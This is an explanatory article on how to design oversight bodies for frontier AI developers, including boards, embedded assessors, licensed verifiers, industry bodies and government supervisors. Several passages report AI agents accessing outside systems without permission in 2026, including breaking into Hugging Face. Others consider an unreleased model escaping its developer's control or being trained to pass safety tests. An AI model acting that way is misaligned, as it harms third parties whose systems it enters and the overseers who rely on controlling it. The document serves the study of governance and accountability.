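# Oversight bodies for powerful AI developers: how to design them to be effective, accountable and not obstructive

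## What is an oversight body for AI developers?

An oversight body for AI developers is a body, inside or outside a company, that checks how the company builds and releases its AI systems and holds it to account. Here, the developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Their overseers range from a committee of a company's directors to a government agency that can impose fines. Most of these bodies are new, and some exist only as plans or bills. Their designers disagree about what an overseer should see, who should pay for it and what it should be able to stop.

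The question became urgent in 2026, when developers' agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) accessed outside systems without permission. Over the summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts the admissions that followed, including one about an Australian government website. In November California sued OpenAI, with the state's attorney general alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". By then OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and six firms had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement. Its signatories are to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

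### Accountability as a relation

People want oversight bodies to hold AI developers accountable, but they use the word "accountable" loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, compared accountability to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Bovens had public officials and European agencies in mind, but his definition does not require the actor to be a public body, so a developer can be the actor and its overseer the forum.

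Each of these steps is necessary. If the developer does not have to inform the forum, the forum must judge from press reports and whatever the released product reveals. If the developer informs the forum but nobody can question it, the result is only publicity. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, come close to this. They often mention test results, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* observes that the details of how testers reached them can be scant, and nobody has to answer a reader who wants more. Bovens makes the same distinction for transparency in general, noting that open records help a forum do its work but no particular forum has to read them. If a forum asks questions but never reaches a judgement, the developer is free to announce that the review went well.

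Scholars have disagreed about whether the last step, consequences, belongs in the definition. Bovens sides with those who include it, because without the possibility of consequences an account is only a "non-committal provision of information". The possibility is enough, and the consequence can be informal, such as bad publicity, a ruined career or a veto over the actor's decision. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. National audit offices usually cannot enforce their recommendations, but they report to parliament, which presses the minister, who presses the agency. This matters for AI because most outside assessors have no powers of their own, so their findings have force only if a board, a regulator, a court or a large customer acts on them.

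The part of the definition that fits AI developers least well is the word "obligation". Bovens allows an actor to impose the obligation on itself, as in a voluntary audit, but says the actor must not be free to give whatever account it pleases. A voluntary arrangement can start as a self-imposed obligation and drift into one where the developer decides what to disclose. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". When the company published its programme in November, researchers said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the terms fell far short of this. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, said that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements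 over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the programme as something "no one was forcing OpenAI" to do. OpenAI deserves credit for acting voluntarily, but the lack of compulsion also allowed it to narrow its promise.

### The kinds of body

The overseer closest to management is a board committee, a group of directors who review safety for the whole board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a model's release until it meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

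An outside assessor is a separate organisation that tests a developer's models or checks its safety practices. An embedded assessor is an outside assessor whose staff work inside the developer, with access to internal systems and people. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four research groups as embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private assessor licensed or designated by government to check AI systems against a set standard. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, list laws on IVOs or similar auditors in four US states. California will designate IVOs but does not require developers to use them, Connecticut has a small pilot, Virginia has only commissioned a study, and Illinois will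 require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028.

A self-regulatory organisation is funded by an industry and makes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. FINRA does this for US stockbrokers. According to a press report relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the three companies plan to create this authority on the same model.

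The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are government agencies that test models, while the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Oversight arrangements can also combine different kinds of body. An embedded assessor may report to a board committee, and a bill now in Congress would have the Department of Commerce license the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that inspect developers.

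### Access, independence and authority

Access, independence and authority largely determine what any of these bodies can achieve. Access is what the body may inspect, such as models, training records, internal documents and staff. Independence is freedom from influence by those with a stake in its findings. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, sets minimum conditions for independence: developers should not own or govern the assessor, do other significant business with it or make any payment depend on its findings, and the assessor should keep full editorial control. Personal ties can also compromise independence. NPR reports that METR has disclosed close personal relationships between some people on one of its projects and staff at AI companies. Authority is what the body may do with a finding, which can include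 giving advice, publishing, ordering a remedy, imposing a fine or, at the strongest, stopping a release.

A designer would want all of these in full, but they can conflict, as access and independence do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and much non-public information, but METR could disclose only the non-public facts they approved. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement. For six weeks, Transluce staff will see material that outsiders rarely see, including internal safety tests, at least one unreleased model and raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). In exchange, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on every request for further access and may ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment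 and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know where the gaps are, but not what was left out.

An invited assessor can be under pressure to avoid awkward findings even if the developer makes no threats. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that access to the next model depends on staying on good terms with the developer, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that close relationships with the developer's staff can have the same effect. Some assessors are under more pressure than others. Buck, who posts under that name on the forum LessWrong, says that his research group, Redwood, could survive losing its official relationships with developers, but an organisation whose whole business is testing unreleased models could not say the same. Uninvited researchers have no such relationships to protect, but they see little, and *Who Can Evaluate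 AI Independently?* (2026) notes that those who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

Authority can also reduce a body's access to information. Buck argues that public comparisons between companies put useful pressure on them but also make it riskier for them to share information with the assessor. The same reasoning applies more strongly to a body that can impose fines, since any document a developer volunteers might support a penalty. This argument is based on incentives rather than measurements of how much developers withhold, and law can change those incentives. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that mandatory audits, standard terms and regulatory oversight partly relieve the pressure these incentives create in other fields of auditing.

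A legal mandate does not guarantee that an overseer will get complete information. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment insurance agency for data on its algorithmic system. The agency relied on an outside developer to produce the data and failed to supply complete, credible records in time, which hampered later audits. The cause seems to have been dependence on a contractor more than any wish to conceal, and AI overseers could easily face the same problem. An overseer also has to know which records exist before it can demand them, and usually it is the developer who knows this.

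### Strong enough to constrain, but not in charge

People want an overseer to be strong enough to make a developer do things it would rather not do, such as wait. They also want the overseer to remain subordinate to law and elected government, and not to run the company. These demands are hard to meet together. An overseer that is too weak makes decisions it cannot affect look more credible. Without the limits on its power, a handful of experts or officials whom nobody can remove decide which technology everyone else gets.

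Bovens's distinction between control and accountability helps separate constraining a developer from running it. Control, he writes, is broader and includes orders, directives and financial incentives that steer conduct in advance, whereas accountability works by making an actor justify itself. An overseer that tells engineers how to train a model is managing. If it instead requires the company to justify a release, and refuses the release when the justification is poor, it is holding the company to account, because Bovens counts a veto among the possible consequences. But actors anticipate judgements, as he concedes, and a developer that expects a refusal will change its training methods without being ordered to. A strong overseer therefore influences management even when it doesn't intend to, which is one reason to care about who oversees it.

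In his description of democratic government, voters delegate to parliament, parliament to ministers and ministers to agencies, and each delegate is accountable to whoever delegated to it. Everyone in the middle of the chain is therefore a forum for those below and an actor before those above. An overseer of AI developers belongs in the middle, where it questions the developer and answers to someone with a public mandate. Kalkar and colleagues, most of whom work for evaluation organisations themselves, accept a limit of this sort for IVOs. They say lawmakers should set the criteria for which systems need checking, and the IVO should apply them without deciding for itself which risks call for regulation. An assessor under a private contract has no such superior, so even if it is expert and scrupulous, nobody the public elected can ask why it examined one danger and not another.

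### A release one month early

An AI developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion might find in tests that its new model sometimes enters computer systems without permission. The safety team has built a safeguard and believes it works, but needs another month to find out. Management wants to release the model now. Some of the company's turnover of about $1.7 billion a month depends on the new model, and a rival is close to launching its own.

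The board committee is well placed to hear about the open question early, if management passes it on. It can call in the safety team, and it can delay the release if its charter is like that of OpenAI's committee. Its views will probably stay within the board. Its members also sit on the board of the company that a delay would hurt, and they get much of their information from the managers who want to go ahead with the release.

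An invited assessor might understand the safeguard better than the directors do, if it has enough time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release. According to the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. An assessor may also face limits on what it can publish. Transluce's agreement, for example, bars it from publishing results on models that are still internal. An assessor on those terms could not stop a release. It could warn the board committee beforehand but could tell the public only afterwards.

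The timing of an IVO's review depends on the statute. A yearly audit that ended in March provides little evidence about a model due out in October; the FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress, would shorten the interval to six months. Even if the IVO examines the right version, the accurate finding here is that the evidence does not yet show whether the safeguard meets the standard. Kalkar and colleagues want that to count as a valid result, so that a developer gains nothing by withholding information. The law determines whether the release then has to wait, and none of the four state laws, as Kalkar and colleagues describe them, makes a release depend on the IVO's finding.

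A self-regulatory organisation could have a rule for this situation that every member had accepted in advance, and could discipline a member that broke it. Its staff would know the business well and could ask for records as a condition of membership. But the developer's competitors would have helped to write the rule. They would benefit if it delayed this release by a month but lose out if it held up their own next model, so it is hard to predict whether they would want it to be strict.

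A government testing institute could try the model and warn ministers or the public. An agency with statutory powers could also demand the test records, interview the safety team and, if the law allows, forbid the release until the month is up. Its officials would have to learn about the safeguard largely from the engineers who built it. If they block the release and the safeguard turns out to work, the developer loses a month's sales of the model and perhaps its lead over the rival. If they allow it and the safeguard fails, the model may break into other people's systems while far more people are using it than in any test.

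## Can a developer's own board oversee it?

Unlike outside assessors, a company's directors can dismiss the chief executive. They can also ask for any document and meet at a day's notice. But whoever appoints the directors can usually replace them, and they depend on investors for money and on staff for almost everything else. A board's power to stop a release may last only as long as these people accept it.

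### Designing a board

A company can also set up a separate group to oversee the risks of its technology. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier call such a group an ethics board in *How to design an AI ethics board*. They discuss the choices a company has to make about the board's remit, legal form and members, how it makes decisions, whether those decisions are binding, and what money and information it gets.

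Whether a board can oversee its developer depends largely on the board's legal form. An internal board consists of employees, who hear from colleagues and know how the company works. But management can disband the board, no court will enforce its decisions, and members risk their careers if they speak against a profitable plan. An external board is a separate legal entity that has a contract with the company. Its members are freer to put the public interest first, and the contract can require the company to follow their decisions. But they will usually learn less about the company, and learn it later. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept an external board with real power, because it would reduce their own.

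Even a binding decision by an ethics board has limited force. If the company releases a model against the board's ruling, it faces at most liability for breach of contract, and by then the model is already out. The contract may also let the directors override a ruling, for instance if they vote by the same majority as the ethics board did. Members of an advisory board can still publish their objections or resign, and hope that customers, employees or shareholders react.

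An ethics board can advise the directors on strategy, review releases, help with risk assessments, check how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles and hear from whistleblowers. A wide remit is not always safer, because the company's own teams may assess risks less carefully if they expect the board to catch their mistakes, and a part-time board may not have time to catch many of them. The ethics board of Axon, which makes tasers and other police equipment, for example, had two official meetings a year.

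Management can influence the board through its funding and the information it receives. A company that pays the board directly can threaten to stop, so Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as a trust that the company pays into years ahead. Managers can also keep the board uninformed without lying, by delaying a document or burying the important part in a long report. Schuett and colleagues therefore advise boards to compare several sources. They expect the most objective information to come from external reviewers and from internal audit, the staff who check a company's controls independently of the managers who run them. Some procedural rules can also weaken the board. If a decision needs a very large majority, the board will tend to do nothing, and if only the company can call an emergency meeting, the board may not meet in time.

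Two early boards failed, one over its membership and the other over its remit. Google's eight-member advisory council on advanced technology lasted one week after its announcement in 2019, because employees and others objected to some of its members. Axon's board lasted three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of its eleven members resigned. Their public protest damaged Axon's reputation, but it also left the board with only two members, and Axon's next ethics body could comment on only a limited number of products.

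### OpenAI's directors

OpenAI's board in November 2023 had more formal independence than almost any company board. It belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business, it chose its own members, and investors such as Microsoft could not vote to remove them. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all the staff then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

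The directors had used the strongest power a board has, and they lost even though nobody could legally overrule them. That is important evidence of the limits of formal independence. It is weaker evidence about safety oversight, because a law firm's later review for OpenAI concluded that concerns about product safety had not prompted the dismissal. The directors also explained very little to the staff or anyone else. A board that could point to a failed safety test might keep more of the staff on its side, although employees whose shares depend on the next release would still have a reason to want it to go ahead.

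OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in 2024. The company's safety framework, which describes how it will handle severe risks, allows the committee to review management's decisions and demand reports. It also allows the board to "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action" (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

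In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public mission alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The committee that can hold back a release belongs to the Foundation, and its power to do so is part of the terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, did not join the company's board, but at the time of the change most of the Foundation's other directors sat on both boards. In late 2025 Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality may help directors speak freely, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the committee quietly delays dangerous models or approves everything.

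### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has a body outside its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who appoint some of the company's directors and elect their own successors. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, call the trust "genuinely innovative" and note that the directors it has appointed now form a majority. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, which Stelling and colleagues examined, the company consults the trust on changes to the policy. Before deploying a model, it also sends the trust its decision to deploy and reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards.

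The policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying the policy out, so the decision did not need the approval of those who received the report. To stop a model, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had appointed, who would then have to overrule the chief executive or replace him. A board majority has a great deal of power, so this could work, but it would be a slow way to settle a dispute about a launch planned for the following week. Appointing directors is the only use of the trust's power that Yoshino and Lemos describe.

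They also criticize how the trust is set up. Anthropic has not published the trust's governing agreement, trustees serve for only one year at a time, and shareholders keep powers to override the trust that few outsiders understand. A year is little time to learn how a developer works, and a trustee who wants another term has some reason to avoid conflict. The override matters more, because shareholders would be most tempted to use it when the trust was about to do something expensive, which is also when the trust would be most useful. Without the agreement, outsiders can't tell how many shareholders an override would take.

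### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has used its power far more often than the others, at least in public. The board decides disputes about what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta must carry out its rulings on individual posts. Yoshino and Lemos, who are board members, count more than 200 decisions and over 300 recommendations. Meta is free to reject the recommendations, but they say it has adopted about 75 per cent of them wholly or in part. That figure is the board's own, and it could include recommendations that Meta mostly rejected.

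Meta built several barriers between itself and the members of its Oversight Board. As Schuett and colleagues described it in 2023, Meta appoints the trustees of a trust and funds the trust several years in advance. The budget was then $20 million a year. The trustees run a company that holds the members' contracts. A formation committee chose the first members, and a committee of the Oversight Board has since proposed new ones. Members serve three-year terms and can be renewed twice. Under the Oversight Board's charter, the trustees can remove members for breaking its code of conduct but not for their rulings.

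Yoshino and Lemos think AI companies could copy much of this. They want funding that the company cannot take back, fixed and staggered terms, removal only for cause, and published decisions with reasons. There are good reasons for these protections, but we can't tell from Meta's record whether a developer would obey a board that had them. Restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, and Meta's board has no power to stop a product. Delaying a frontier model by a month could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars, and the developer might fight such a ruling even if it had accepted 200 others that cost it little.

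### What developers have put in writing

Most developers have promised much less than OpenAI or Anthropic. The study by Stelling and colleagues, first published in December 2025, covered the safety frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one as promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion from 0 per cent, if its framework never mentioned the practice, to 100 per cent. One researcher did the initial governance scoring, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

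The median overall score was 18 per cent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34. The median for governance was 20 per cent, but a company that copied its peers' best practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75, a larger gap than in any other part of the study. Stelling and colleagues think this may be because board committees and internal audit are old practices in banking and other industries, so a developer could adopt them without inventing anything.

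| Developer | Board risk committee | Internal audit | External audit | Governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 50% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | 12% |

OpenAI's framework described a board committee with wide powers but no internal audit, so the committee could demand a report from management but had no staff of its own to check its accuracy. Anthropic had more checks below board level. For example, employees could anonymously report a breach of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer could go to the directors. But its framework described no dedicated risk committee. Of the twelve companies, only the South Korean firm Naver matched OpenAI's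 score for board oversight, and seven had nothing on internal audit.

These numbers measure documents, so a company with strict private habits and a vague framework would score badly, and a company with a detailed framework would score well even if it broke its word. In one example from the study, xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing a report on its tests, although its framework committed it to sharing the results. The scores also depend on judgement, and SaferAI had helped one of the twelve, the Emirati company G42, write its framework. Some documents have since changed. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment closed. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in one version of its framework but only an "appropriate governance function" in the next, so readers can no longer tell who is supposed to object.

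### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence would fill some of these gaps if its signatories carried it out. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's new term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

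- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and models that enter computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
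- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The internal team would do much of the work of internal audit, which the frameworks of OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia did not mention when Stelling and colleagues scored them. It would give the directors a source of information besides the managers who want to launch. The quality of that information depends on whether the team reports to those same managers, and the summaries of the Accord describe only the auditor and the board committee as independent.

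The Accord leaves a great deal to the companies. According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it has no penalties, no agency to supervise compliance, no rule defining an independent auditor and no requirement to publish audits. When an auditor reports a serious problem, the directors must see that the company fixes it, but the text doesn't require the company to delay the release until it has. In the case of the safeguard that needs another month, a committee could allow the release, ask for the work to continue and still claim to have complied with the Accord.

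Officials and the companies set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing. According to CNA, they agreed that each company would form its internal team and announce a process for its internal controls by the end of the year, which is also the deadline for hiring the auditor. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance, which is softer wording than they accepted for the auditor. The announcement contained no report that any company had completed a step.

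Pressure to meet the deadlines will have to be mainly political. In October Trump created an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, but El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing at the time that gave it a role in enforcing the Accord. Members of the task force did attend the December meeting, so someone in government is at least following progress. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) gives the task force 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February, just after the last of the companies' deadlines. The signatories accepted in the text that turning the four layers into law may one day make sense.

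### Testing whether a board can say no

Outsiders cannot confirm that any of these arrangements works as well as it appears to on paper. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for whether a claimed power works. Under this test, a developer that says someone can stop a model should publish the name of the person accountable for the decision, because responsibility tends to disappear inside a committee, and the date the arrangement took effect. It should also publish a number that others can check, such as how many decisions somebody challenged and how many changed as a result. Finally, it should show that someone has used the stop or tested it in front of independent observers, or admit that neither has happened.

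Many stops might mean that the overseer is alert, or that the company's earlier checks are poor and bad plans keep reaching the overseer. The paper gives more weight to how many decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop was necessary. It recommends that the company record each important decision before acting on it, including who supplied the evidence, who objected and who decided. The public would see a summary, but the objectors' names would stay confidential so that a junior engineer could object safely.

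By this standard Meta's Oversight Board does best, since it has dates, published decisions and a power it uses regularly, although a group makes its rulings. OpenAI's committee has a known chair and a formal power, but no published count of challenges or stops. Anthropic's trust cannot halt a model itself, so it has no such power to test. Of the items on the list, the Accord so far has only dates. OpenAI could improve its position at little expense by running a drill in which the committee halts a mock release while an outsider watches whether the engineers obey. Nvidia's framework already commits the company to regular safety drills for emergencies.

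One drawback of the test is that a named official who expects blame for any accident might refuse everything, much as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that a review should judge the decision on what the official knew at the time, and should treat a reasonable decision as defensible even if the outcome was bad. This rule is sensible but would be hard to follow after a disaster. Rosenbacke and colleagues derive their proposals from older institutions and theories of governance, and they acknowledge that this does not prove the measures will work in an AI company.

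### What directors know and how long they last

The best argument for internal oversight is that insiders can see a problem early and act on it at once. OpenAI's experience in 2026 weakens the claim that they see it early. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a brief by a UN scientific panel, recount that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. By then the agents had broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems. The engineers had full access and the right skills. Directors, who meet occasionally and rely on summaries, would probably have understood even later.

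Poor information is the easier problem to fix. A board committee can have its own technical staff, hear directly from internal auditors and whistleblowers, and receive an outside assessor's findings before management edits them. None of this requires a new law, and directors could vote for it at their next meeting. A well-informed committee could also delay a release within an afternoon, while an outside body might still be negotiating for access to the model.

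The risk that directors will be replaced is harder to remove. Fixed terms, prepaid budgets and removal only for cause protect them from a chief executive who wants to punish them for a decision. These measures would not have saved OpenAI's directors in 2023. They already had most of the formal protection a board can have, but they could not run a company whose staff were about to leave. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose to test a supervisor's independence by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". For a board, the test should also cover whose departure would ruin the company.

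A well-informed board can probably hold back a release when the delay is tolerable and staff understand the reasons for it. That covers many ordinary disputes, perhaps including the safeguard that needs another month. The board is much less likely to succeed if investors and employees believe that waiting would put the company behind its competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that someone the company cannot dismiss should also have the power to stop a model, first under a contract and later by law.

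Until a developer agrees to that, it could at least make its board harder to override in secret. One proposal is for each company to publish a list of who can stop what, who can override them, and which outside body must be told of an override. Without such a rule, if a committee blocked a model and the owners replaced the committee's members, the public would learn the new directors' names but might never learn that a model had been blocked.

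## Should the overseer be a government agency, an industry body or a licensed private firm?

Owners and staff can defeat a developer's own directors, so most proposals for stronger oversight place some of the power outside the company. The proposals differ on who should hold that power. Government officials could supervise developers directly, as they already supervise large banks. The industry could fund a common body to inspect its members, under the supervision of a government agency. Or the government could license private firms as inspectors and require each developer to hire one.

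Whichever kind of overseer a country chooses, it has to settle who sets the safety standard, who inspects the developer, who decides what to do about a bad result, and who can remove an overseer that performs badly. It is hard to tell from a proposal's label how it divides these jobs. Under a government licensing scheme, for example, private firms may decide in practice what counts as safe.

### Supervision by officials

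Ordinary regulation sets rules in advance and punishes firms that break them. Supervision relies more on the judgement of officials. Peter Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, describes it as wide discretion combined with powers to gather information. A bank supervisor can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. If she finds a problem, she can ask the bank to fix it quietly, investigate further or start formal proceedings. Discretion and the power to gather information depend on each other, because the right to demand more than a standard report is of little use unless officials can choose what to demand.

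For AI, the legislature would set broad goals, and officials would work out what those goals mean for each developer. The same officials would inspect developers and decide what action to take. Wills suggests letting them prohibit, delay or undo a release, or order changes to a model. Because a supervisor isn't licensed, ministers or legislators have to replace its leaders or change its powers if it does badly.

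Wills would let officials supervise with this much discretion only if no other kind of regulation could do the job, the goal mattered more than the risk of trusting them with such freedom, and supervision could achieve the goal. He argues that supervising developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic meets these conditions. The first is hard to establish, since governments have barely tried the alternatives on AI developers. His argument is stronger against detailed rules than against licensed verifiers, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether a model is safe. A rule that named particular tests could miss the real danger, and developers could train their models to pass those tests.

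A more intensive form of supervision assigns a permanent team of officials to follow each developer all year. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff working on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such teams spend most of their time on reports that the banks send daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly. They also regularly meet people at the bank, from directors to specialists, and choose some subjects for closer examination.

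An AI team could work similarly. It would normally check how the developer manages risk, and would repeat a safety test itself only if the result looked surprising. It might also read logs of the models' outputs and samples of their chains of thought. The officials could work from their own offices, as British bank supervisors mostly do. Inspectors have offices at American nuclear plants because the hazards there are physical.

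The best reason to supervise a developer all year is that some dangers arise long before a release. A company may use an unreleased model to write code or help build its successor, and that model could escape the company's control, damage its systems or be valuable enough to steal. A check at release would come too late. A supervisor who met OpenAI's engineers every week might have pressed them sooner about the odd network traffic of May 2026, but might also have accepted their first explanation.

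This kind of supervision is expensive per company, but there are few companies to supervise. A government that supervised five developers with teams as large as those the Federal Reserve used would need 75 to 100 people. Regulators usually recover such costs through fees. Finding that many people who understand frontier models and would work for a government salary would be harder than funding them.

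Even a team of 20 can't read everything, so supervisors would still see the company largely through documents that its staff had chosen and summarised. Banks ban employees from discussing work on personal messaging services, which supervisors cannot inspect, but employees can still talk privately in person. Companies have some reason to cooperate, because hiding something risks a longer and more expensive investigation. Officials who work with a company for a long time may also come to see problems as its managers do.

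The United States has no such system for AI. CAISI works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind only by agreement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

### An industry body on FINRA's model

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that US stockbrokers pay to regulate them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) describe his plan in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United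 States once the process had been shown to work.

FINRA writes rules for brokers, examines them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its decisions and can ultimately withdraw its registration. This arrangement gives an industry body real force because a broker that deals with the public generally has to be a member. An AI body would lack that force during the voluntary period, since a developer that disliked a finding could leave. Somebody would also have to decide when the process had been shown to work well enough to become compulsory, and the developers would have a strong interest in that decision.

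Thirty days is also a short time for a difficult case. Suppose a developer submits a model whose safeguard needs another month of work. The body must either test the model without the finished safeguard or wait and have no time left to test it before the planned release. It could ask for a second testing period, but it could insist on one only if Hassabis's plan gave it that right.

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same template, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing. In September, the White House and six companies instead signed the voluntary Accord, which creates no common inspector. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning is closer to the FINRA template. The three companies can set it up without a new law, but they would probably need one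 to make their competitors join.

Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom used to be senior AI officials at federal agencies, think a body like FINRA could be a reasonable choice. They see five unresolved questions about its design, including how to keep it independent of the companies that fund it. They compare the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. FINRA tries to limit this problem by having more public than industry governors on its board. But public governors can also acquire conflicts of interest, and the board may lose focus on the public's priorities.

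This problem is harder in AI because an industry body would have few members. FINRA has thousands, so losing one would do it little harm. If five developers funded an AI body equally, each would provide a fifth of its budget, and if any of them left, a large part of frontier development would fall outside its oversight.

National security raises a difficulty that FINRA has never had. A test that shows how a model could help to make a weapon is dangerous information, and a body with early access to every developer's models would be an obvious target for spies. If intelligence agencies took charge of the body to protect it, the public might learn very little about its work, but without the agencies' help, testers might not know which threats to look for. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a small group with security clearance pass on intelligence that improves the tests, without letting the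 government write them. They also propose deciding, before the first secret finding, what the body may publish, what it tells only the developer and what it classifies.

Allied governments may not accept an American body funded by American companies as a judge of international standards, and Americans may not trust one that ignores jobs and privacy. The body also needs access that a developer cannot withdraw. It needs skilled staff too, but most people with the right skills now work for the developers. There is no settled way to measure the safety of a frontier model. Tests become outdated as models improve, results often omit their uncertainty, and a certificate for one version may be little evidence that the next is safe.

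Nguyen and colleagues would address these problems by dividing the work. AI companies would not fund the writing of standards. They would instead fund shared testing tools and commit to several years of money and access, including to unreleased models. Institutions with a record of public service, such as the research organisation RAND and the Center for Democracy and Technology, would carry out the evaluations. This arrangement is more independent than FINRA, but FINRA writes the rules, examines members and disciplines them itself. If separate bodies do these jobs, each can blame the others when a dangerous model gets through.

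### Regulatory markets and Ball's bargain

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market in regulation. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to develop ways to achieve them. Each company in the industry would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The government would check whether the regulators' clients achieve the outcomes, and withdraw the licences of regulators whose clients don't. Hadfield and Clark hoped that competition between regulators would produce better and cheaper methods than officials could write into rules.

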